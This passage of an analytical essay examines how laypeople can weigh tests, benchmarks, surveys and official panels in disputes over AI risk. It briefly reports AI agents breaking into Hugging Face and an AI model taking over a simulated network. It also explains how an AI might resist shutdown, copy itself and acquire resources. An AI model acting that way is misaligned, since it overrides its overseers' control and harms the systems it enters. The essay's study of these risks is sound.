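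Levy is probably right about disputes that have lasted for decades, but tests help a layperson more than he allows. He grants that anyone can see whether ChatGPT is working or producing nonsense, but replies that where results are so easy to read, people have already used them to end the dispute. In AI, however, new results appear every month, and people go on quoting experts long after a test has made their opinions out of date. Readers still need some trust, since few of them watch a test being run. But believing that an organisation timed some programmers and reported the times correctly takes much less trust than believing its opinion about the future of AI. Independent tests with published data are also one of the mechanisms Levy asks for.

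### A trial that contradicted the forecasts

One such test measured whether AI tools make experienced programmers faster, a question on which almost everyone agreed. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised controlled trial for METR with 16 developers, who had on average five years' experience of the large, long-established software projects they worked on. The developers listed real jobs, such as repairing faults or adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI tools for each job. They completed 246 jobs between February and June 2025. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

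The trial's result can overrule opinion because AI use was assigned at random. If developers had chosen when to use AI, they might have kept it for the easy jobs, and a difference in time would have shown only that easy jobs are quick. The developers also defined each job before the coin toss, so producing more lines of code could not by itself count as higher productivity.

Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result. The experts had read a detailed description of the trial, and most could earn up to $50 for an accurate answer. The table shows their forecasts alongside the measurements, including those from a second trial.

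| Estimate | Change in time when developers may use AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economics experts | 39% shorter |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Forecast by the developers | 24% shorter |
| The developers' own estimate after the trial | 20% shorter |
| Measured, February to June 2025 | 19% longer (interval: 2% to 39% longer) |
| Measured from August 2025, returning developers | 18% shorter (38% shorter to 9% longer) |
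| Measured from August 2025, new developers | 4% shorter (15% shorter to 9% longer) |

A job that took 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, yet the developers believed afterwards that it had taken 80. They had predicted fairly well which jobs would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and outcome both with and without AI, but they misjudged the tool's effect. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it instructing the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

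The experts were wrong about this trial, but that does not show they were wrong about AI in general. Becker and colleagues warn that people who know a huge project well have the least to gain from an assistant without that knowledge, and that the tools may well speed up work on small or unfamiliar projects. They also say that later models might speed up these same developers.

That seems to have happened. In February 2026 METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Both groups were now faster with AI on average, but both intervals include zero, so the data are also compatible with no effect or a small slowdown. METR calls the figures an unreliable signal and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50%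 said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without it, and these are the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged some developers from taking part.

Anyone who still cites the 19% slowdown as a fact about present-day AI is therefore relying on a good test of tools from early 2025. The second trial is recent, but its measurement is poor, so it doesn't prove a large gain. METR's judgement that developers were probably faster by early 2026 draws on conversations with participants as well as the data, so accepting it again means partly trusting METR.

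Even if a test clearly showed that AI makes programmers more productive, it could not settle whether companies produce much more software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times, using records of 300 million work events. The tools raised coding productivity, but the companies' output of software did not rise in proportion. With AI agents, which carry out longer stretches of work by themselves, the delay moved to code review, where colleagues took longer and a larger share of the changes needed revision.

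### Testing what a laboratory says about itself

The developers' mistaken estimates matter because much of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from people's reports about their own work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but reported only a 1.4 to 2 times increase in the value of the work. Speed can increase more than value because people use a fast tool for jobs that were hardly worth doing before. METR's staff, who knew about the developer trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

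Self-reports inside Anthropic are larger still. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews during an 11-week investigation by METR. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, also drew on the test scores of released and unreleased models and on figures for computing power and staffing.

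METR found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It tentatively estimated that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. On a simple reading, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. That is well short of 12, and just short of the doubling attributable to AI that Anthropic said in its September system card it had not seen. Anthropic's statement and METR's "roughly twice as fast" can both be right, though METR's interval is wide enough that AI alone could have doubled the pace.

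Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include models from other laboratories. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not resemble the more open-ended parts of research.

A reader cannot redo the analysis either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had the right to say so and to outline what was missing. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. Yudkowsky's principle does not apply to an argument whose main premises are redacted, so the public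 must judge METR's conclusion by how far it trusts METR.

Still, an outside check is better than a company's statement about itself, even when the evidence is hidden, partly because the checker can disagree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

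Another outside check concerned hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release, saying it was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on a cyber range, a practice network for simulated attacks. The attack had 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. Mythos Preview completed all of them in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps over the ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The range had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so the result supports Anthropic's claim of an unusual capability but doesn't show that the model could take over a well-defended company's network.

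### A result that both sides can cite

Some tests produce results that both sides can quote. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real biology laboratory. It addresses the fear that large language models (LLMs) could help untrained people make a biological weapon. One group could use LLMs and the internet, and the other only the internet. The main measure, or primary endpoint, was whether a participant completed a set of core tasks that together imitate the work of producing a virus. The success rate was 5.2% with LLMs and 6.6% without them.

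The group with AI did slightly worse, which someone who doubts the danger can cite as support. But with groups of about 77 people, those percentages amount to four successes against five. Hong and colleagues later pooled the individual tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People who fear the danger can cite that estimate, or even the upper end of the interval.

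The difference on the main measure was not statistically significant, which means that chance alone could easily have produced it. Such a result shows that AI had no effect only if the trial would probably have detected one. Suppose AI had doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. A rough calculation suggests that a trial of this size would still have had about a 72% chance of finding no significant difference, compared with about 95% if AI made no difference. The likelihood ratio in favour of "no difference" over "doubling" is therefore 0.95 ÷ 0.72, or about 1.3. A reader who had thought the two equally likely would now give "no difference" a probability of 57%.

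The interval ranges from AI reducing success on a typical task by about a quarter to multiplying it by more than two and a half. The trial therefore gives good reason to doubt that these models made novices five or ten times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but it cannot distinguish between no help and a moderate amount.

The trial also tested only the language models of mid-2025, and AI laboratories have released several generations since. A trial of physical laboratory work takes months to run and more to analyse, so by the time the results appear, many people have stopped using the models tested. The participants were novices, and trained biologists might gain more or less from the same advice. Someone who cites the finding to show that the models of late 2026 are harmless or dangerous also needs an argument about how much has changed.

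### Reading a score

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for comparing AI systems, are cheaper than trials and produce a single number, but that number can depend on how the test is set up. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which people can solve. On 3 September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another.

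The scores differed because of the harness, the software that presents the task to a model and manages what the model can see of its own earlier work. The foundation got the lower score with its Standard harness, which does not favour any company, and the higher one with a harness that had features designed by OpenAI for managing the model's working memory. OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, meaning that the benchmark can no longer measure improvement. ARC Prize uses 62.7% for like-for-like comparison, and says that it is not claiming Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities.

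The Next Web ran the headline "OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model", which is a little unfair, because a harness cannot solve anything without a capable model inside it. The 62.7% score is the better one for comparing Astra with a rival, alongside the rival's score in the same set-up. The 99.9% score is better for judging whether any system built around Astra can do these tasks, and the answer is very nearly yes. The two scores do not show progress over time, because both date from the same day. Neither settles whether Astra is AGI, which depends first on what people mean by the term.

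METR's time horizons, the measurements behind the mid-2028 extrapolation in Chan and colleagues' paper, have a similar problem. In June 2026 METR published three different horizons for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and said that the figures were not robust. Anyone who quotes only one of the three is presenting their own choice of figure as METR's result. METR had already warned that its current tasks give unreliable results for horizons above 16 hours, because too few of them are long enough to show where the best models begin to fail.

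A benchmark can also contain mistakes. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that laboratories used for years to advertise their models' skill. OpenAI, which had prepared this version of the benchmark in 2024, published an audit of it in February 2026. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved all 500 problems could therefore have been marked wrong on about 82 of them and scored about 84%. The auditors also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which raises scores because a model can pass from memory.

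These two faults work in opposite directions, so nobody can correct an old score by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. A model may fail because a test rejects a correct answer, or pass because it recalls the solution. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. OpenAI's reputation had little to do with how convincing this conclusion was, because the audit made a claim about specific tests, and another programmer could read those tests and see whether they reject a correct answer.

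### When no test exists yet

No benchmark measures the chance that AI will destroy humanity this century, but people who disagree about it can look for a question that will be answered sooner and whose answer ought to change their minds. They can use a method psychologists call adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree in advance on what evidence would count and work together to find it.

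In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 11 experts in relevant fields who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. After weeks of reading background material and debating, neither group had moved substantially towards the other. The median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. FRI published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

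The participants then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change the view of at least one side. They concentrated on those that would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that AI systems can, without human help, copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

To judge a crux, each participant has to say how likely each answer is and how likely they would then think the catastrophe is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a concerned participant would go from 20% to 25% if the answer were yes and to 15% if it were no, while a sceptic would go from 0.12% to 1% or to 0.02%. A no would shrink the gap from about 20 percentage points to 15, while a yes would widen it to 24, even though both participants would be more worried. A good crux is reasonably likely to get an answer that narrows the gap by moving one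 side further than the other in the right direction.

By this measure, FRI expected one of the strongest cruxes to close about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of roughly twenty. That is very little after weeks of work by well-informed people, and it suggests that no single test before 2030 will bring the two sides together. However, the study had only 22 participants, and its forecasts date from 2023, before any of the systems tested above existed, so other people might name better cruxes today.

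The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a broader set of harms, which included very low well-being and large falls in population as well as extinction. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon severe harm could happen and whether it would include extinction. A debater who cites the superforecasters' 0.12% to show that they think AI is safe omits the 30% estimate for this broader question.

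## Judging what each authority is in a position to know

Most of the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study were superforecasters, while their opponents were experts on AI or a related field. Each side had a skill that the other lacked, and weeks of debate did not settle which skill mattered more. When no test can decide a dispute, a layperson needs to find out whether each authority's skill covers the question and whether that authority has had access to the evidence. An authority can have one without the other. A virologist may know exactly which laboratory step beginners fail at without ever having used the unreleased model in question, and an engineer who uses that model every day may have no practical experience in biology.

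### Five skills behind one word

In disputes about AI, the word "expert" covers at least five skills. Some people build AI systems, and others measure what the finished systems can do. Forecasters estimate how likely future events are. Specialists in biology, computer security or labour markets know the fields in which any harm would happen. The fifth is judging how much risk is acceptable for a given benefit, though that may not be a skill.

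Different experts can each assess only part of the claim that AI will help someone cause an epidemic that kills a million people by 2030. A builder can say whether the next models will probably be more capable in biology. An evaluator can test whether novices do better laboratory work with a model than without one. A virologist knows what remains to be done after the laboratory work, and a forecaster can examine how often people who had the means for such an attack have tried one. Their training doesn't equip any of them to decide how much medical progress would be worth giving up to lower the risk.

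Skill at one of these things is poor evidence of skill at another. The programmers in METR's first trial were very good at their work, but they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise. People with contributory expertise can do a field's work and add to it. People with interactional expertise cannot do the work, but can discuss it competently because they have spent a long time among those who do. Someone who only relies on what an expert friend tells them has neither kind. Collins spent many years among physicists searching for gravitational waves, and when he answered technical questions in a blind test, specialists could not reliably tell his answers from a physicist's. A journalist or regulator with years of such contact can be a good guide to what AI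 researchers take seriously. But because interactional expertise comes from listening to a community, it tends to include that community's blind spots.

Levy borrowed the term "epistemic trespasser" from *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), a paper by the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Trespassers find it hard to notice their own mistakes because they lack the knowledge that would reveal them. Ballantyne also points out that many questions are "hybridized", meaning that a good answer needs evidence or methods from several fields.

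Catastrophe from AI is plainly a hybridized question, so almost everyone who gives a probability for it is trespassing on someone else's field. Hubinger trespasses when he forecasts how governments will behave, and so does Huang. Accusing either of trespassing therefore doesn't settle which of them is right. The concept is more useful for working out which part of a claim lies within the speaker's own field and giving that part more weight.

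### What a Turing Award shows

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on deep learning, the method of training large neural networks behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could destroy humanity, and LeCun dismisses the idea. The prize shows that all three have contributory expertise in building AI, but because they shared it, it gives a layperson no reason to prefer one of them to another.

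*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a 2023 essay, examines how far that expertise extends. A friend of its author had long been unconvinced by arguments about the dangers of AI, but changed his mind when Hinton spoke out that May. The author asks whether this was sensible.

The essay gives the three men the credit due to anyone with 30 to 40 years in deep learning. It ranks them below the researchers who build the newest models on the details of those models, because by its count the three had produced only one major paper in the previous five years. It also credits them for correctly backing neural networks when most of the field preferred symbolic AI, which works by explicit rules, and for persisting through a lean period from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s.

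The author then takes back part of this credit. The three pioneers chose neural networks because they resembled the brain, but the networks probably succeed because they can represent very rich patterns in many dimensions. The pioneers also failed to foresee how fast AI would advance in the years just before the essay, though hardly anyone else did either. The author concludes that they still deserve more weight than most other sources. But nobody understands superintelligence as well as the physicists of the 1940s understood the atomic bomb, so any single expert deserves less weight on this subject than on most others, and the friend's view had moved too far.

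A reader replied that the pioneers wanted to imitate the brain because it is so capable, and that this led them to capable networks. The reader also asked why anyone should assume that the brain's abilities have nothing to do with rich representations. The author answered that the pioneers had still followed a resemblance instead of reasoning from first principles. Hinton was still looking for a more brain-like way to train networks in 2022. By his own account, he became worried about superintelligence when he realised that the standard method, backpropagation, would beat anything modelled on the brain.

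The reader has the stronger argument, because the correct prediction was about which research programme would succeed, which is very different from predicting whether humanity will survive its success. Someone who correctly predicts that a method will work still deserves credit, even if the explanation was incomplete. It also counts somewhat in Hinton's favour that he gave up an idea that had guided his whole career.

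A stronger reason to listen to Hinton and Bengio is that people who build large networks know how little anyone understands about what happens inside them. Most arguments that AI is dangerous use that ignorance as a premise, and Hinton and Bengio can speak about it with authority. LeCun can speak with equal authority about what present networks do badly. Estimating a probability of extinction from either premise also requires predicting how companies, governments and other AI systems would respond, which is not the work for which the three won the Turing Award.

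The essay is now out of date in one respect. Bengio has since led the International AI Safety Report and become co-chair of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, so he has spent years working with specialists in the harms. That work gives him a claim to interactional expertise in their fields, which the award alone did not.

### Do AI researchers know the arguments?

AI researchers may know how to build AI without knowing the arguments that it is dangerous, so it is worth finding out how many know those arguments. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and about a sixth worked in industry. Fewer than a dozen were safety researchers, most of whom came from the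 fellowship that funded the survey.

Respondents rated their knowledge of four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents with very different goals to pursue some of the same intermediate aims. For example, an AI told to cure a disease and one told to make money would both do better if they stayed on, so both would have a reason to resist being switched off.

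Field wrote in the paper's summary that only 21% of the experts had heard of this idea, but that figure counts only those who knew it well or fairly well. About 16% more knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Most of these researchers still lacked a working knowledge of one of the main arguments for danger. They could have reached a sound view by another route, since 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in advanced AI, far more than knew the technical term.

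Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that people overstate the catastrophic risks. The correlation was −0.23, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 none. Squaring it shows that familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in that opinion. This figure does not support Field's description of the link between unfamiliarity and low concern as strong.

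The gap looks larger for another idea, but only about 25 respondents were familiar with it. This was scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those familiar with it, 15%, or about four people, agreed that we can always turn AI off if it behaves badly, compared with 41% of the other respondents.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be true, but the correlation would look the same if people who were already worried had sought out the research, or if joining a safety fellowship gave people both the vocabulary and the concern. Astrologers know more astrological terms than astronomers do, but that isn't evidence for astrology. The survey also did not measure how well people knew the arguments *against* catastrophic risk.

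One part of Field's survey could have separated cause from effect, because it randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, and one was a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift was not statistically significant. This is some evidence against the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they read more. The evidence is weak because the reading took only a few minutes and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each text.

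Sceptics can also cite the results, because the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the rest did. Each side can therefore argue that the other lacks relevant knowledge.

### Who has seen the evidence

Skill is of limited use without access to the system in question, and the main kinds of authority differ widely in what they can examine.

| Authority | What it can usually examine | What it usually cannot |
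|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | Their own unreleased models, training methods and internal records | Other laboratories' unreleased models and records |
| Outside evaluators | Selected models and records, for a limited time and on agreed terms | Whatever the laboratory withholds |
| Academics | Published models, including the inner workings of those that anyone can download | Models that laboratories hold back |
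| Officials | Briefings, and in a few countries the results of government tests | Most systems at first hand |

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much access can matter. Suppose two people, both honest, are asked whether a laboratory's unreleased model can run a long hacking operation without help. An employee who has tested the model might say yes 80% of the time if it can and 20% if it can't, a likelihood ratio of 4. An academic who has used only last year's models might say yes 50% of the time if it can and 40% if it can't, a ratio of 1.25. A reader who began at even odds would move to 80% after a yes from the employee, but only to about 56% after a yes from the academic.

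A laboratory employee's advantage shrinks for questions about the more distant future. Seeing the next model a few months early helps in judging what AI will do next year, but much less in judging whether AI will have killed everyone by 2036, because nobody has inside evidence about that. A reader can ask insiders whether their view rests on unpublished evidence. If it doesn't, their being insiders adds little to the arguments that everyone can read.

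Access does not guarantee good judgement either. Nobody had a closer view of the work than the two people whose tenfold gains METR disbelieved.

Outside evaluators see less than the laboratories do, and the laboratories set the terms of their access, but the evaluators usually know more about measurement. Academics are increasingly at a disadvantage because companies now withhold some of their most capable models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But academics can publish work on open models in enough detail for others to repeat it, which matters more for a claim about how neural networks behave in general than for one about a particular product.

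Officials mostly depend on what other people tell them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the United Nations set up, found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* reports that when the UN Security Council discussed the existential risks of AI in September, it heard from the heads of AI companies, and that Bengio was the only speaker from outside the industry apart from the members' own representatives. If a diplomat repeats a claim she heard there, it carries the same authority as it did coming from the person who briefed her.

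### What an official statement certifies

Official bodies produce statements about AI through different procedures, and the procedure behind a statement determines what its authority covers. A citation that begins "the UN says" or "the government has found" doesn't show which procedure was used.

In the International AI Safety Report, experts review and summarise existing research. Governments commissioned it at the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes the first full edition as the work of 96 experts, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD. The authors can use work that has not been peer reviewed if they judge it to be of high quality. The rules, set out in the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety* (2024), require them to explain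 where and why experts disagree, and allow them to record dissent.

The result is a reliable account of opinion and evidence, but it often doesn't settle the question. On loss of control, the 2025 edition reported that some experts find it implausible, others think it likely, and others give it a modest probability but worry because the harm would be so severe, as quoted in e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*. The 2026 edition says that up to 2030 AI progress could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its present pace, or accelerate sharply if AI begins to speed up its own development. A sceptic who quotes the first possibility, or an alarmed reader who quotes the last, is not citing a prediction. The range shows only that a large and varied group of experts did not think the evidence ruled out any of the three.

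Bommasani distinguishes such synthesis from forming a consensus, which he thought no institution was doing for AI policy when he wrote. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors meet repeatedly to work through their disagreements. When they can't agree, they describe the competing interpretations and express uncertainty in fixed terms, each tied to a numerical range of probability.

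Staff at the UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, test models themselves, often by agreement with the companies. AISI's finding about Mythos Preview covers only what the model did on one practice network. Citing it as the British government's opinion that the model is too dangerous to release adds a judgement that the test did not include.

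#### The UN's scientific panel

The UN's panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Its *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, represents "a broad consensus", but no member has to endorse every point, and the text does not give the official view of the UN or of any government. According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), Maria Ressa, who chairs the panel with Bengio, said that the panel included a finding only if it had broad scientific consensus. A claim may therefore be missing from the report because it is false, or merely because it is too recent or too disputed to have met that standard.

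It is unclear how strictly the panel filters what it reports. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected that the panel had not explained what counts as consensus or what happens to minority views. They thought it had played down disagreements, which it is supposed to document alongside agreement. They also noted that the panel criticises the industry for assessing its own products, but relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them when it describes what AI can do.

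These complaints are fair, and they limit how much a citation of the panel can show. Broad agreement among 40 scientists from 37 countries is good evidence that a finding is not one faction's opinion. But without a stated threshold for agreement, outsiders can't tell whether 25 or 38 members agreed with a particular sentence. The critics stress that they have found no evidence that anyone has captured the panel. One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel.

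The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, about the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's statement announcing the brief, identifies three conditions that were present together in that incident: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel finds that stopping this incident does not show that people can reliably control AI agents. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable. Reporting that the UN expects humanity to lose control of AI would therefore misstate both the source, which is the panel, and what it claims.

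#### When governments conflict

At the launch of the July report, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). He was drawing a political conclusion from the panel's findings, whereas the panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it. Someone can accept every finding and still reject his advice, for instance because they expect hasty rules to do more harm than late ones.

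Governments disagree even about whether the panel should exist. When the UN General Assembly voted on its appointment in February 2026, 117 countries were in favour, and the United States and Paraguay were against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Russia and China voted with the majority. The delegates were voting on an institution, so neither the 117 votes in favour nor the American vote against is good evidence of how dangerous AI is. Most of the delegates also came from countries that cannot test a leading model.

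Official US statements have also conflicted with each other. Bommasani contrasts speeches by two vice-presidents at international summits. In 2023 Kamala Harris urged governments to address the full spectrum of AI risks, including threats to humanity as a whole. In 2025 J. D. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The evidence about AI changed between the two speeches, but so did the administration and its priorities. Each speech is about what one would expect from that administration whatever the facts, so its likelihood ratio on a question about danger is close to 1.

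Government actions also need careful interpretation. In June 2026 a directive from the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide, and the suspension ended after 18 days. Tucker and colleagues attribute both the order and its reversal to executive discretion rather than a process set out in law. Neither action by itself establishes whether the models were safe.

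The conflict continued at a summit in Barbados in November. Guterres called for an international framework with independent oversight by next year, while the agreement President Trump had reached with company heads in September relied mainly on self-regulation, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* noted. The two men disagree about who should supervise AI companies, which depends heavily on values and on trust in institutions. No laboratory result could show that either man is right, though evidence that self-regulation or international oversight had failed would carry some weight.

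### Where 272 experts agreed, and where they did not

Individual experts have narrow knowledge, so one approach is to ask many specialists and let each answer only within their own field. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, did this with 272 experts from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the spread of everyone's answers and the reasons behind them, and may then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

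The experts considered 24 risks. For each one within their expertise, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They also rated who was vulnerable to it and who was responsible for addressing it. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating of vulnerability or responsibility as a consensus if more than 60% of the experts chose the median answer and at least 90% were within one point of it on a five-point scale.

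The experts agreed mostly at the extremes of the scale. They rated ordinary users and the public among the most vulnerable, and assigned the most responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. They reached consensus on 81% of the combinations of group and risk with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

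Some of that contrast comes from the rule for consensus. If the median is 5 on a scale that stops at 5, at least half the experts chose 5, so they are already close to the 60% that consensus requires. A median of 3, however, can arise even when hardly anyone chose 3. The experts probably did agree more about the extreme cases, but the two percentages overstate the difference.

Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes are, especially for risks with no historical precedent, such as AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. On average, the experts put the probability of a catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities at 21.5% if companies and governments took no new precautions, with an interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval describes uncertainty about the average, not the spread of opinion. The same average could come from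 a panel in which everyone says 21.5%, or from one in which half say 1% and half say 42%.

The experts also disagreed about which risks were most worrying. Each could name three of the 24 risks as top concerns, so if they had chosen at random, about 12.5% would have named each risk. In the survey, 26.8% named weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice.

In the 21.5% figure, "catastrophic" covered more than a million deaths, but also financial losses above $100 billion or comparable damage to things such as democracy. A cyberattack that killed nobody would qualify if it caused losses that large. The figure therefore doesn't support Hubinger's estimate for extinction or contradict Huang's.

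The panel's members were specialists in AI risk, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Some of the experts had volunteered, perhaps because they were worried, and each rated the risks they had chosen to study. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. The study is more useful as a guide to which risks specialists take seriously and whom they hold responsible than as a forecast, because no one was chosen for skill at forecasting.

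### Disagreement as a sign of an immature field

Some of the people who fear AI most see experts' disagreement about its risks as evidence that the field is immature. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, from If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. It argues that practically every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that a global thermonuclear war risked catastrophe, whereas even the three winners of the Turing Award for deep learning are split two to one over AI. Experts in a mature field, it says, do not disagree so deeply about how their own machines work.

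Immaturity in a scientific field is usually reassuring. Physicists could not have built an atomic bomb while they were still arguing about the basic properties of matter. One argument is that AI is different because companies *grow* their systems by training them, and so can make them more powerful without understanding them. If so, disagreement among AI experts is not evidence that the dangerous stage is still far away.

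The book concedes that disagreement among experts does not establish its thesis, and advises readers to judge the arguments for themselves. The concession is needed because experts would also disagree if AI were immature and harmless. But their disagreement does count against the claim that the field has understood its systems and found them safe.

The nuclear comparison is also uneven. The Manhattan Project's scientists would have agreed on what a thermonuclear war would do *if* it happened, but people who understood the bomb well disagreed for decades about how likely such a war was and how to prevent it. Most of the dispute over AI is about probability, and experts can disagree widely about that even in a mature field. If AI is so immature a field that nobody understands these systems well, Hinton's and Bengio's forecasts lose authority along with LeCun's.

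## Counting experts: surveys, open letters and independence

Even if one expert's forecast about AI deserves little weight, the forecasts of a thousand experts might together deserve a lot, depending on how many of them would have noticed if the others were wrong. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but a listener who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from a follower.

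### What a second expert adds

Goldman demonstrates this with likelihood ratios. Suppose that expert X believes a claim and expert Y agrees. Their combined likelihood ratio is the product of two fractions:

P(X believes it, if it is true) ÷ P(X believes it, if it is false)

× P(Y agrees, if X believes it and it is true) ÷ P(Y agrees, if X believes it and it is false)

The first fraction is X's own likelihood ratio, and the second is what Y adds. A blind follower is certain to agree with X whether the claim is true or false, so the second fraction is 1 and the follower adds nothing. Someone who agrees with X 40% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, also adds nothing. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

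Suppose a reader starts at even odds, and X would believe the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The table shows how much difference four kinds of second opinion make.

| Second opinion | Agrees with X if the claim is true | Agrees with X if the claim is false | Combined ratio | Reader's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4 | 80% |
| A blind follower | 100% | 100% | 4 × 1 = 4 | 80% |
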